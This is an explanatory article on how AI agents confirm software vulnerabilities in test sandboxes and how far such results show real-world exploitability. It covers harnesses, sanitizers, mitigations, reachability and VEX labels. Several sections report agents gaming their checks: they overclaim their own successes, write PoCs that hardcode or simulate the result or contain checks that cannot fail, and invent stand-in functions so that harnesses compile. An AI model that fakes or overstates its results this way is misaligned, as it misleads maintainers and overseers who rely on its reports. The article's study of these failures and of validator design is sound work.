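# Sandbox-confirmed exploits and real-world exploitability

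## What does it mean to confirm an exploit in a test environment?

Vulnerability research is the search for defects that an attacker could use against a program or the people who run it. Human reviewers and automated testing tools have long done this work, and AI agents now do a growing share of it. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software through which the model reads files, runs commands and acts on the results. Besides flagging suspicious code, an agent can run the program in a test environment, an isolated container or virtual machine that holds a copy of the software. If the agent triggers the fault there and provides steps to reproduce it, researchers call the finding confirmed. What the result implies for the same software in daily use depends on what the agent ran and observed.

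### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

In a hypothetical example, a library (code that other programs call) has a function that copies a record into a buffer, an area of memory that here holds 64 bytes. A tester writes a small program that passes the function a 200-byte record. The copy runs 136 bytes past the end of the buffer, and a memory-checking tool stops the program and gives the tester a report of a buffer overflow.

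If the function's author meant it to take records of any length, the overflow is a bug, meaning a defect in a program, whether or not it matters for security. It is a vulnerability only if it lets someone do what the software's security rules forbid. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, a condition with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. The rules' examples of impact are more access for an attacker, less availability of the target, and other violations of security policy. An entry in the program's public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, called a CVE, means that an authorised body, often the software's own maker, judged that a vulnerability exists, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

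The 200-byte record is a proof of concept (PoC), an input or program that triggers a claimed flaw on demand. An exploit uses one or more vulnerabilities to gain something, such as running the attacker's code or reading a secret. The two terms overlap in practice. For example, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses "proof-of-concept exploit" for what a model from the AI company Anthropic submits when it searches for flaws, though some of these submissions only crash the program.

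The tester's small program is called a test harness. The manual for LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a tool that feeds generated input to software to detect crashes, describes the equivalent as a function that accepts an array of bytes and uses them to exercise the interface under test. A harness lets a tester run one function without starting the whole product, but it also means that the harness, rather than the product, determines what the function receives. AI researchers also use "harness" to mean an agent scaffold. *ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents a "security harness" that is a team of cooperating agents.

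The word "sandbox" is also ambiguous. In AI evaluations it usually means the test environment, but in a browser it means a process sandbox, a defence shipped to users that confines a part of the browser after an attacker has taken it over. An exploit that "works in the sandbox" may therefore have run in a test container with no process sandbox.

The memory-checking tool is a sanitizer, a set of checks that the compiler builds into a program. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation describes a common sanitizer that catches errors such as access beyond a buffer's end and use of memory that the program has already released. The tool stops the program at the first error. LLVM says it "does not produce false alarms", although the same page warns of false positives from one check on data containers. It is also unfit for production software. An alarm on the 64-byte buffer therefore establishes that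 memory misuse happened in that build on that run, but not whose fault it was or what the shipped build, without the checks, would have done.

Shipped builds have mitigations, protections that leave a bug in place but make it harder or impossible to exploit. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026), a benchmark of exploit writing, uses several, including the stack canary, a secret value in memory used to detect when an overflow has overwritten a function's return address, and address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which places code and data at unpredictable addresses. Severity is a rating of how much harm a vulnerability could do and how easily. It is usually scored from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where "high" starts at 7.0 and "critical" at 9.0 (Sophos, *Prioritizing patching*).

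### How an agent confirms a finding

Carlini and colleagues start a container with no internet connection, put the program and its source code inside, and give the agent a prompt that essentially asks it to find a security vulnerability. The agent reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what might go wrong, and runs the program to test it, adding debugging output where that helps. It repeats this as often as necessary, then either concludes that no bug exists or produces a report with a PoC and the steps to reproduce the fault. Many copies work in parallel on different files, starting with those the model ranked most likely to contain interesting bugs.

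A fresh copy of the model then receives the report and is asked whether it is "real and interesting". This step is meant to filter out bugs that are technically valid but affect almost nobody. Professional human reviewers check the most severe findings before Anthropic contacts a maintainer.

This procedure relies mostly on what the agent observes when it runs the program. For memory bugs that is usually a crash or a sanitizer alarm, and Carlini and colleagues write that such tools "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". That is true of whether memory misuse occurred, but the tools are less reliable for showing whether the program or the test harness caused it. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports that AI-written harnesses produced 15 true positives and 43 false crashes, some because the harness supplied a wrong buffer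 size. Anthropic's agents run the actual project, which should lower that risk.

Many flaws cause no crash. For example, a login page that admits the wrong person keeps running normally. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect check doesn't work for such logic bugs. Planted secrets can be used to check for these instead. Oke and colleagues run the web application and the attacking agent on separate machines, and hide random values in places that only a successful attack could reach, such as a protected file or a database row. The agent submits what it finds to a separate checker, which holds the true values and reports only whether the submission matches. For attacks that make the target connect back to the attacker, the checker waits for the connection on a port that the agent's machine can't reach, so the agent can't fake it.

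The separation matters because agents are poor judges of their own exploits. On a synthetic set of web flaws with known answers, when agents judged their own work, only 42% of the successes claimed by the team's full multi-agent system were real, as were 19% of those claimed by a simple single agent. With the checker, the share is 100% "by construction", since the system reports only what the checker has accepted. Anthropic's second reviewing agent falls between these arrangements because it doesn't judge its own work but is another copy of the same model.

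Capturing a planted secret shows that an attack worked, but not which flaw it used. In ExploitGym, where agents receive a known flaw and must turn it into code execution, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured the secret in 226 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 and used the intended flaw in 120. Wang and colleagues needed a judging agent to determine which exploits used the intended flaw. In a check against human labels on 58 runs, a judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed every time, while one built on Claude erred twice, both times by accepting an exploit of an unrelated bug. Only the Claude judge assessed the Mythos Preview runs, so the 157 may be slightly too high. That count is more relevant to a maintainer who wants to know whether a particular bug is dangerous, while the 226 is more relevant to someone worried about what the model could do to a machine.

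### A ladder of evidence

"Confirmed" can thus mean anything from an alarm in a ten-line test program to the takeover of a fully patched server. Researchers have begun to grade these outcomes. Anthropic sorts crashes into five tiers, from a basic crash to full control over which instructions the program executes next. In one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source projects, its older model Claude Opus 4.6 reached the third tier once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten targets. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 16 separately checked steps. Both scales measure what an agent can make a given target do. The six-level scale for judging a finding has to start lower, with whether the test resembles the product, and end higher, with real attacks.

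The lowest level of confirmation is a crash in a test harness, as in the 64-byte example. The alarm proves that this function, on this input, writes where it should not. It does not show whether any real program would pass the function 200 bytes, or whether the harness broke a rule that every real caller obeys.

The next step is to crash the shipped program with input from outside, such as a file someone opens or a packet that arrives over the network. This proves that an attacker's data reaches the flawed code and that the fault exists in the version people use. Sometimes the crash is itself an attack. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let a remote attacker crash any machine that answered ordinary network connections, and an outage does real harm to a server. In other cases an attacker can do little more than cause the crash. A flaw in the video library FFmpeg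 let an attacker write a few bytes out of bounds, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to build an exploit on it. If the shipped program doesn't crash, the bug may still be exploitable. One ExploitGym task came with a five-line PoC that crashed only a debug build of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, while the release build reported a harmless error. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found another way to trigger the same bug in the release build and achieved code execution, with the main defences turned off.

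The third rung is control over memory, where the attacker can repeatedly choose what the program reads or overwrites. Lee and Brumley test this by placing a random number in memory and having the submitted code fetch it over several rounds, so that an address copied from an earlier run fails. Passing proves that an attacker can build on the bug, though perhaps only within a confined area. V8 has a further defence, the heap sandbox, which isolates the engine's own objects within a single process. ExploitBench shows how many findings reach one rung but not the next. Agents received 41 known V8 bugs and the patches that fixed them. In its best of three attempts per bug, GPT-5.5 triggered 27, gained some control inside the heap sandbox on 13, and escaped it on 2. Mythos Preview managed 37, 35 and 21. The two models were fairly close in the number of bugs they triggered, but much further apart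 on the higher rungs.

A test can also confirm code execution in a stripped-down target, as in ExploitGym's main results. Wang and colleagues rebuilt ordinary programs without sanitizers, which abort at the first violation and so prevent exploitation, and switched off the standard mitigations. Success proves that the bug can support a complete attack when few defences are in place. It doesn't show that the attack would survive ordinary defences, and most of the successes disappeared once the team switched them back on. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the team didn't have a known working exploit for every task. An agent that gave up may have lacked skill or may have faced a bug that nobody could exploit.

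Code execution on a hardened default installation removes much of that doubt, because the defences are the ones users have. It can also show that a flaw is more exploitable than the source code suggests. Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing service of the FreeBSD operating system. From the code, Carlini and colleagues might have assumed that stack canaries would stop the exploit, but the attempt showed that the compiler had placed no canary in that function. The test doesn't establish how many machines run the service, expose it to strangers and lack the fix. Some results fall just short of this rung. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached code execution on 18 of the 41 bugs with V8's own defences on, but the target was V8's standalone shell, which runs outside the browser and so lacks its process sandbox.

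Use in a real attack is the highest level of evidence. It comes from victims, investigators and monitoring, and no test environment can supply it. CVSS version 4.0 separates it from the lower levels in its "exploit maturity" field, whose values are attacked, proof-of-concept, unreported and not defined (Rapid7, 2023). An observed attack shows that somebody found the flaw worth using, but not how many victims there were. A flaw with no reported attack may still have been used in one that nobody noticed.

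Some flaws skip rungs. A login bypass requires no control over memory, so an agent that demonstrates one on a default installation has reached the fifth rung almost directly. Memory bugs, which make up most of what agents confirm with sanitizers, usually have to go through more rungs, and they can stop short of causing harm in four ways.

A test harness that overflows a function's 64-byte buffer may not have found a serious vulnerability. The function's documentation may limit records to 64 bytes, in which case the function is sound and the error is in the test code. If the function is at fault, every program that uses it may still reject longer records first, so an attacker can't reach the flaw. If long records do get through, mitigations may stop the program before the overflow gives the attacker anything beyond a crash. Even a working attack may achieve very little, for instance if it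 only closes a program that the attacker was running on their own machine, which is a low-severity vulnerability at most.

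## Can a crash in a test harness come from the harness itself?

Suppose the documentation for the function with the 64-byte buffer forbids longer records, so the tester's 200-byte call misuses it. AddressSanitizer's report is still accurate, and its line number points into the library, where the bad write happened. The report doesn't show that the mistake is in the test harness, because the tool checks memory accesses against buffer bounds, not the documentation.

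### How a harness breaks a library's rules

Harnesses can also break rules that have nothing to do with length limits. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* describes HarnessAgent, a system in which a language model writes harnesses for fuzzing, which means running code on huge numbers of generated inputs until something breaks. Some of its false crashes came from harnesses that called an internal function before the library was in the state that the function requires, much like reading from a connection that nobody has opened. Other harnesses mishandled the ownership of memory by freeing an object that the library still owned, skipping a required clean-up call, or using the wrong function to free something. The sanitizer then reports a use of freed memory or a leak, and it may well place the bad access inside the library because the library was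 the next code to touch the object. Still other harnesses passed arguments that make no sense to the function, such as an option that doesn't exist.

The bug is in the library if a program that obeys the library's rules could produce the same crash. Otherwise the bug is in the caller, although a maintainer may still choose to make the function more robust. A library's rules are rarely all written down, so a harness author, human or AI, has to infer many of them from code comments and from how existing programs call the function.

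### 112 real bugs and 43 false crashes

Carlini and colleagues claimed in April 2026 that sanitizers separate real bugs from hallucinations "perfectly", citing a result from Firefox. By Anthropic's own count, all 112 bugs it sent to Mozilla, the browser's maker, were true positives, which is a striking result for any bug-finding method.

In tests of HarnessAgent, about three quarters of the crashes came from the harness, by the researchers' own count. They took recent releases of 11 open-source libraries, had a model pick up to 300 security-relevant functions in each, and obtained working harnesses for about 1,850 functions. Fuzzing each harness for an hour produced 15 true positives and 43 false crashes. The results varied a lot between libraries. All nine crashes in libpcap, which captures network traffic, were false, as were 11 of the 12 in the image library libtiff. In liblouis, which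 translates text into braille, four of five were real. The researchers attribute the false crashes to the strict internal rules of complex C libraries, which the harnesses kept breaking.

Both results can be right, partly because the tests ran different things. Carlini and colleagues have their agents run the actual project, whereas HarnessAgent's model wrote both the caller and the input, often for internal functions that no outsider calls directly. When Firefox opens a crafted web page, Firefox's own code determines which functions to call, in what order and with what lengths. If the page causes it to pass 200 bytes to a function that accepts at most 64, Mozilla has a bug to fix in either the calling code or the function. An attacker may still have no way to cause a crash found in the real program, but the fault is in the program rather than in test code.

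The two figures also count different things. The 43 false crashes are raw fuzzer output, while the 112 are bugs that Anthropic chose to report. A team that discards its false crashes before reporting can send only valid reports even if most of its crashes were false. We can therefore infer little from the Firefox result about how many crashes were discarded, or from HarnessAgent's result about how many bad reports would have reached a maintainer.

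"Perfectly" is too strong for Anthropic's findings as a whole. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms upheld 1,726 of the 1,900 Mythos Preview candidates they reviewed, or 90.8%, though the rejections may have had nothing to do with harnesses.

### Checking the harness before reporting the crash

*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed crashes from the fuzzer to the maintainer's reply within a single system, QuartetFuzz, so its results show how much the filtering matters. QuartetFuzz uses AI agents to write harnesses and requires each harness to meet four conditions.

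Logic correctness means that the harness's own code has no bugs. The test is to record the calls that the harness makes to the library for each input, then replay them in a fresh process without the harness's code. If the harness crashes but no replay does, the harness's own code is at fault, perhaps because data left over from one input spoiled the next. The 64-byte example would pass this test, since a direct call with 200 bytes crashes too. It fails the API protocol compliance condition, under which a harness may only make calls that the library's rules permit, with permitted arguments, in a permitted order. Before any harness exists, one of the agents works out these rules by reading the code's comments and finding programs that already use the function, and it cites a file and line for each rule.

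Security boundary respect concerns harnesses that call internal functions. Public functions often check their input before passing it to internal ones, so a harness that skips them can cause a crash that no ordinary caller could. The condition requires that some harness using only public functions, and using them correctly, could crash at the same place. Entry point adequacy requires that the chosen function lead to the code under test and to operations that could corrupt memory, so that the fuzzer doesn't spend its time on harmless helper code. Nobody can check these conditions exactly from the source code. QuartetFuzz approximates them using a map of which functions call which, inputs that an agent designs to break its own harness, and a model's judgement.

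On 23 open-source projects, QuartetFuzz produced 115 harnesses and 81 sanitizer crashes. It attributed 44 of the crashes (54%) to its own harnesses, which it then fixed. It reported the other 37 and five more that it found later by starting from better inputs. When the paper appeared, maintainers had fixed or confirmed 29 of these 42 reports, rejected two and not yet answered 11. Most of the reports were therefore good, even though most of the crashes came from faulty harnesses. The published false-positive rate of 4.8% is a little low because it counts the unanswered reports as correct. Among the 31 reports with a verdict, the rate is 6.5%. All 11 unanswered reports went to projects with which the team had no prior arrangement, and those maintainers' verdicts would be the most informative.

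The paper also says that false crashes made up as much as 94% of the total in earlier work. That figure appears to come from NEXZZER, an older tool that builds harnesses by program analysis and discards 93.96% of its crashes as misuse of the library. It describes raw crashes rather than reports, and it isn't about language models. Sheng and colleagues also collect high false-crash rates from other earlier tools: 51% for Hopper, another older tool, and 84.4% of 199 crashes for CKGFuzzer, which does use a language model. In PromeFuzz, also built on a language model, only 2.7% of crashes were real before filtering and 89.7% after it. A raw crash from an automatically written harness is more likely than not to be false, but after good filtering, most of the remaining crashes can be real.

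Experienced developers make the same mistakes. The team audited 586 harnesses in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service that continuously fuzzes more than 1,000 open-source projects. People who knew the library well wrote most of these harnesses. The team found 53 that broke the conditions on logic or protocol, and maintainers confirmed 45 of them. Fourteen were producing false crashes.

False crashes have already reduced maintainers' trust in automated bug reports. Before the main experiment, the team wrote to the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about working together on AI-written harnesses and bug reports, and 58% never replied. The paper describes 24% as receptive and 10% as refusing outright, though it is unclear whether these are shares of all 50 or only of those who replied. Maintainers' main worry was that earlier automated tools had sent them many reports with convincing sanitizer output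 for crashes that the harness had caused. A maintainer has to work through the library's code to discover this, which can take far longer than the tool took to file the report.

### Tests that fake the flaw

A test program can also mislead by never running the code under test. HarnessAgent reports that when a model couldn't find the right function in a project, it sometimes wrote a stand-in so that the harness would compile. With little information about the project, DeepSeek V3.2 produced 61 harnesses that passed the usual automatic checks, and 24 of them contained invented definitions. Showing the models real examples of how to use the function eliminated the problem for Claude Haiku 4.5 but hardly helped DeepSeek, and 23 of its 70 harnesses still contained invented definitions. If the stand-in replaces the target function, a crash reveals a bug in code that the model made up. HarnessAgent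 now rejects any harness that defines its own function under the target's name.

The same thing happens with PoCs for flaws that don't corrupt memory, where there is no sanitizer and the PoC itself often has to check whether the attack worked. *I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit* (Gezgin, Das et al., 2026) gave three models 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects, such as flaws that let an attacker run commands or write files outside the intended folder. For each flaw, an agent wrote a Java program that was supposed to attack the project through a public entry point and print a success marker if the attack worked. The agent could revise the program up to ten times after feedback. The validator accepted a PoC if it exited normally and printed the marker. In most runs, the PoC also had to reach a suspicious spot picked out by a static analyser, which examines code without running it.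 The researchers then reran the accepted PoCs, logged which lines executed, and compared them with the method known to contain the flaw.

The validator accepted 116 of 338 runs, but only 65 of those (56%) reached the vulnerable method. Without the analyser's help, agents passed 52 of 60 runs but reached the flaw in only 22. Model quality explains only part of this, because the two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, passed 34 of the unaided runs and reached the flaw in 17. When the PoC had to reach the suspicious spot, the share of passing runs that missed the flaw fell from 58% to 33%, but the team warns that the prompts also differed, so the comparison isn't clean.

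Gezgin and colleagues read the false successes by hand and found that some PoCs hardcoded the result, so the PoC's own code produced the expected effect. Others simulated the flaw. One PoC for a bug in an archive-unpacking library attacked its own unsafe unpacking routine instead of the library. Some had checks that couldn't fail, such as a PoC that printed a success message even after its own test came out negative. Another created the expected file by using the library normally, with no attack. The team also describes PoCs that called one method after another with different arguments to see whether anything would happen. In other cases the error came earlier, when a model wrote a vague description of the flaw or chose a spot in unrelated code.

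The 44% may be too low, because a program can run the vulnerable method without exploiting it. The first version of the paper gave a higher figure, 71.5% invalid after manual inspection. The later version reports manual inspection only for PoCs that had already failed the location check, which makes 44% easier to interpret. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may cheat less or succeed more often. But the weakness is in the validator, which accepts a message printed by the agent's own program as proof. Oke and colleagues avoid this by planting secrets, since an agent can't print a random value it has never seen.

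Another remedy is to fix the harness in advance and let the agent supply only the input. Sheng, Kezic and colleagues (2026), part of the QuartetFuzz team, did this in *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, a benchmark built from 77 published bug reports in 43 projects. The agent can read the harness but can't change it, and a separate tool runs each submitted input three times. A crash counts if all three runs end in the same type of fault with the same functions at the top of the crash report, unless it happened in the harness's own code or the run printed nothing. Claude Opus 4.8 caused at least one valid crash in 60 of the 77 tasks.

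This rule depends on where the crash happens, regardless of its cause. If a harness misreads its own input and crashes there, the benchmark ignores the crash. If a harness passes 200 bytes to the 64-byte function, the bad write happens inside the library, so the benchmark counts it. Every harness comes from a published report and has already exposed at least one reported bug, which makes gross errors less likely. But agents also get credit for previously unreported crashes, and the benchmark doesn't trace those to their cause. In one task, Opus 4.8 produced 11 distinct crashes while the two smaller Claude models produced none. Some of the 11 may be the same defect reached by different routes, and the scoring doesn't show how many a maintainer would accept. The score measures skill at causing crashes through a given harness, as designed, but it isn't a count of library bugs.

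### Harnesses that hide real bugs

A harness can also be too strict, so that a real bug causes no crash. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in an Android audio driver in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*. They use their harnesses with a static analyser, which tracks every value a variable could take, and not with a fuzzer, which tries examples, but an over-strict harness would cause either tool to miss a real bug.

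The driver takes a 64-bit integer from a user's program, rejects it if it is greater than 16, and copies it into a 32-bit integer that sets the limit of a loop writing to a 16-entry array. The copy keeps only the lower 32 bits, so an extremely negative number can pass the check and become 17, which makes the loop write past the end of the array. A model writing a harness for this code could sensibly assume that the number runs from 0 to 16 and restrict the input to that range. The analyser would then find no overflow in the harness, even though the driver has one. A language-model filter and a manual review had both already dismissed the warning about this bug.

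To prevent such mistakes, Li and colleagues don't let the model choose values for the numbers that matter, and instead let each one take any value its type allows. The system also checks that the harness passes through the steps listed in the original warning. They tested it on warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. With four different models, the system dismissed between 78 and 102 of the false alarms and none of the bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, it dismissed more false alarms but also between 11 and 18 of the 40 bugs, depending on the set-up. Missing none of 40 bugs is a good result, but a system that misses as many as 7% of bugs could still do so by luck, and the checks don't prove that a harness has preserved every path to the bug.

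Attempts to remove false crashes can introduce this error. In the 64-byte example, a tester might add a line to the harness that skips any record over 64 bytes. That is the right fix if the documentation sets the limit, but it hides a real overflow if the function is meant to take records of any length. HarnessAgent's validation step carries this risk because it treats a crash in the first 60 seconds of fuzzing as a sign of a bad harness. A real bug that is easy to trigger could lead the model to rewrite the harness until the crash disappears. QuartetFuzz instead uses a model to try to determine the cause of each crash, and some of the 44 crashes it attributed to its own harnesses may have been real bugs.

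The audit of OSS-Fuzz harnesses found two bugs that had been missed because the harnesses were faulty. One harness for OpenSSL, the widely used encryption library, called functions in the wrong order. Correcting the order exposed a read past the end of a buffer in code for the old DES cipher, a bug that had been there for more than 25 years. A harness for the HTML clean-up tool tidy-html5 left out a required call, and adding it revealed a memory leak. Developers fixed both bugs.

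## Can an attacker reach the flawed code from outside?

Suppose instead that the library's developers meant the function with the 64-byte buffer to take records of any length, so the overflow is their mistake. Two products use the function. An accounting program imports records from files and rejects any longer than 64 bytes before it calls the library. A web server passes the library whatever its visitors send. Both products contain the flaw, but only the web server lets a stranger trigger it. Researchers call a flaw reachable if input that an attacker controls can get to the flawed code in a program as people deploy it.

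The accounting program is safe because it checks its input. Other programs may be safe because the maker left the flawed code out of the build or switched it off by default. The flawed code may also receive data only from a source that the project trusts, such as a settings file that only the administrator can edit. Or the attack may require the privilege it would grant. For example, an overflow that makes someone an administrator gains them nothing if only an administrator can plant the long record.

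### The official reasons for "not affected"

Software suppliers can state such reasons formally in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) document. Its author, usually the supplier, gives a product's status for one known vulnerability as not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists five justifications for "not affected".

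| Label | When it applies | With the 64-byte function |
|---|---|---|
| `Component_not_present` | The product doesn't contain the component | The product doesn't include the library |
| `Vulnerable_code_not_present` | The product contains the component without the flawed code | The compiler stripped out the function |
| `Vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` | The product contains the flawed code but can never run it | The product uses other parts of the library and never calls this function, even indirectly |
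| `Vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary` | An attacker can't influence the code to trigger the flaw without exploiting another vulnerability | The product calls the function only on short records that it builds itself |
| `Inline_mitigations_already_exist` | An attacker can influence the code, but a built-in protection blocks the attack | The product rejects long records before the call |

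The accounting program gets the label `Inline_mitigations_already_exist` because an attacker can send it a long record, but the program's own check stops it. A trusted settings file fits `Vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary` if outsiders can't write to it. CISA's example is a logging routine that runs only during installation or after a hardware fault.

Code that is off by default doesn't fit the list well. CISA counts a protection as an inline mitigation only if neither the attacker nor the user can disable it. In its example of closed network ports, the user can't open them either. If any customer can enable a feature, the accurate answer is that some installations are affected. *Advisories*, the security firm Hacktron's list of flaws it has reported, includes one in Nuxt, a framework for building websites. The flaw lets an attacker run code on the server, but only if the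 site uses an optional feature called component islands in a particular way. Some set-ups are vulnerable even if the developer never explicitly enabled the template compiler the attack relies on, so a quick check of the settings can be misleading.

The list also has no label for an attacker who already holds the privilege. The closest is `Vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary`, which fits if an outsider would first have to break in by other means. It fits less well for partial privileges that some systems grant freely, such as the network-administration permission that a few of Mythos Preview's Linux exploits need to take over the whole machine. CISA acknowledges that its list isn't exhaustive.

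CIRCL's *VEX records*, a public database from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, holds more than 294,000 VEX statements. In one, on a flaw in the MySQL database, the software company Red Hat marks 202 product entries as fixed and 126 as known not affected. CISA describes these statements as assertions that a reader may accept or not. Each covers one known vulnerability, and chained attacks, in which one flaw opens the way to another, are out of scope. An input check therefore justifies "not affected" for the accounting program even if an unknown bug would let an attacker get around the check. CISA has since archived its guidance on VEX, but researchers still use VEX labels to test AI agents.

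### How often do programs call the flawed code?

Most programs use libraries that other people wrote, and those libraries use further libraries. Common scanning tools compare the names and versions of these dependencies with a database of known vulnerabilities. Such a tool would raise the same alarm for the accounting program, the web server, and a third product that never calls the function.

In *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023) examined 3 million recent packages from Maven, the main repository for Java libraries. About a third had a known vulnerability somewhere in their direct or indirect dependencies. The researchers then built call graphs, which map the functions that each function can call, and found a path to the vulnerable code in fewer than 1% of all the packages. Counting dependencies alone would therefore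 overstate the number of affected packages more than thirtyfold.

The 1% is a rough estimate of the share that an attacker could exploit. It can be too high because a call path doesn't show that an attacker chooses the data travelling along it, and too low because a call graph can miss calls that a program selects only while running. It is also an average over many flaws, so a bug in a function that nearly every user of a library calls would reach a far larger share of those users.

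The JavaScript evidence is similar but less striking. In *SōjiTantei*, Chinthanet, Gaikovina Kula and colleagues (2021) studied 78 vulnerabilities and 780 projects that depended on the affected packages. For 68 of the vulnerabilities, at least one project never reached the flaw. Their tool's verdicts matched manual inspection 83.3% of the time.

A tool first has to know exactly which functions contain the flaw, and *VEX-Bench* (2026) describes even this as challenging. It also points out that call graphs are hard to make both sound and precise. A sound graph includes every call that could happen, but usually also many that couldn't, which cause false alarms. A tool can make the graph more precise by removing impossible calls, but aggressive pruning may remove real ones too. Even when a path is correct, exploitability may also depend on configuration and environment. VEX-Bench therefore tests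 AI agents on the whole judgement, using 75 expert-labelled cases in Python, Java and Go, and scores both the status and the VEX justification. *SCARVA* (2026) adds cases with no known vulnerability, to catch agents that invent one.

Running the code avoids some of these problems. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) did this for skills, which are add-on packages that give AI agents extra instructions and code. An attacker could not reach most of the known vulnerabilities in the skills' dependencies. One flaw in aiohttp, a Python networking library, was reachable, but only by a remote client, not through the agent's input. By contrast, a live agent executed the attacker's payload in 97 of 200 sampled skills whose own code had been flagged. A skill's own code receives its arguments straight from the agent, so there is little to stop an attacker's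 text from reaching the flaw. The 1% figure for Java dependencies is therefore a poor guide to how often attackers can reach flaws that an agent finds in an application's own code.

### Cloudflare's Trace stage

Many bug reports don't address whether an attacker can reach the flawed code. GitHub, a software hosting platform that pays outsiders to report bugs in its own service, complains that many AI-assisted reports rely on unrealistic attack scenarios, according to CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop*. GitHub now wants bug finders to confirm that an attack works in real-world conditions.

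The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare made this question part of its own search for bugs. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories, using an eight-stage scaffold. In the first stage, Recon, an agent reads the repository and writes a description of its entry points and trust boundaries, the places where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. About fifty Hunt agents then work at once, each looking for one type of attack in one area, and they can compile and run PoCs. In the Validate stage, a separate agent with a different prompt tries to disprove each finding and can't add its own. Gapfill sends poorly covered areas back for another pass, and Dedupe merges findings with the same root cause.

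Cloudflare checks reachability only after that, in a stage called Trace, which it calls "the stage that matters most". For each confirmed flaw in a shared library, it starts one agent for every repository that uses the library. Each agent has an index of where functions appear across all the repositories, and decides whether input from outside the system can reach the flaw. For the 64-byte function, the agents examining the accounting program and the web server should reach opposite conclusions. In the Feedback stage, each reachable path becomes a new task for the Hunt agents in the repository that exposes it, and a final stage writes a structured report.

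Cloudflare asks "is it buggy?" and "can it be reached?" separately because the model answers narrow questions better. The two questions also need different information. Whether the function overflows depends only on the library, so one answer covers every product, but whether an attacker can reach the overflow must be answered for each product. An agent that has seen only the library can't answer that. Splitting the questions also keeps a convincing answer to one from being mistaken for an answer to the other. Other models that Cloudflare tried often found a bug and explained well why it mattered, but stopped without establishing whether anyone could exploit it.

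Cloudflare didn't publish how many findings survived Trace, so the size of its effect is unknown. As Cloudflare describes it, the agent judges from reading code, and it may wrongly call a flaw reachable or unreachable. But Cloudflare has an unusual advantage because it owns both the libraries and the products that use them. The maintainer of a public library can't list all the programs that call it, let alone read their code.

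The answer depends partly on defenses outside the code. Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026) recommends putting a filter in front of an application to admit only requests of a known valid form. A filter that blocked long records would protect the web server without any change to its code. Cloudflare sells such filters, so it has an interest in this advice, but the point holds for anyone's filter. An attacker may therefore be able to reach the flaw at one company but not at another running the same server, and no one can tell which from the source code alone.

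### NOVA's downstream exposures

Launching an attack from the application itself gives stronger evidence than reading the code. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026) reports that NOVA, a system built by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, did this on a large scale. NOVA finds flaws with AI agents, writes PoCs and replays them in a clean environment. In two months it produced 14,090 findings in 3,915 open-source projects.

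The evidence on reachability comes from 5,421 findings about packages and the software that depends on them. Of these, 1,280 were flaws in the packages. The other 4,141 were what Zou calls downstream exposures, cases in which an application can reach a flawed package through its own code. NOVA had a working PoC launched from the downstream application for 2,776 of these exposures, about two thirds. In the 64-byte example, such a PoC would send a long record to the web server and make the function overflow, which would show that no check along the way stops the record.

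The remaining 1,365 exposures have no such PoC. Zou writes that the team didn't rely only on import checks or dependency graphs, but whatever else it used is weaker evidence than a working attack. It is also unclear where in each application the PoCs began. Many of the projects NOVA scanned were small packages that other software uses. If a "downstream application" is itself such a package, an attack through its public functions may still need another program to pass in the attacker's data, and that program might check the length first. The 4,141 also can't be compared with the 1% for Java, because NOVA counted the exposures it found and Unit 42 didn't publish how many applications used a flawed package without being able to trigger the flaw.

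Outsiders can't currently resolve these doubts. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* points out that Unit 42 named no affected project, published no CVE identifiers, and didn't say when it reported the flaws to maintainers. Withholding details of unpatched flaws is normal and sensible. Anthropic does it too, but Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of some of their reports so that readers can later check that Anthropic had them at the time. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against newly discovered flaws, which gives it a reason to prefer large numbers.

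An outside researcher found a flaw in libheif, a library that decodes images. Hacktron then reported that the flaw exposed Discourse, a program for running online forums, because anyone able to upload a malformed image could get it to the library. Discourse's advisory (CVE-2026-32882) confirms that an attacker could run code on the server this way. It credits Hacktron and lists the fixed releases, so forum administrators can check whether they are affected.

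### An impossible condition in OpenBSD

Reviewers can be confident that an attacker can't reach flawed code and still be wrong. Mythos Preview could use a flaw to crash OpenBSD machines over the network, even though the code that crashes runs only if one number is both small and large, which seems impossible.

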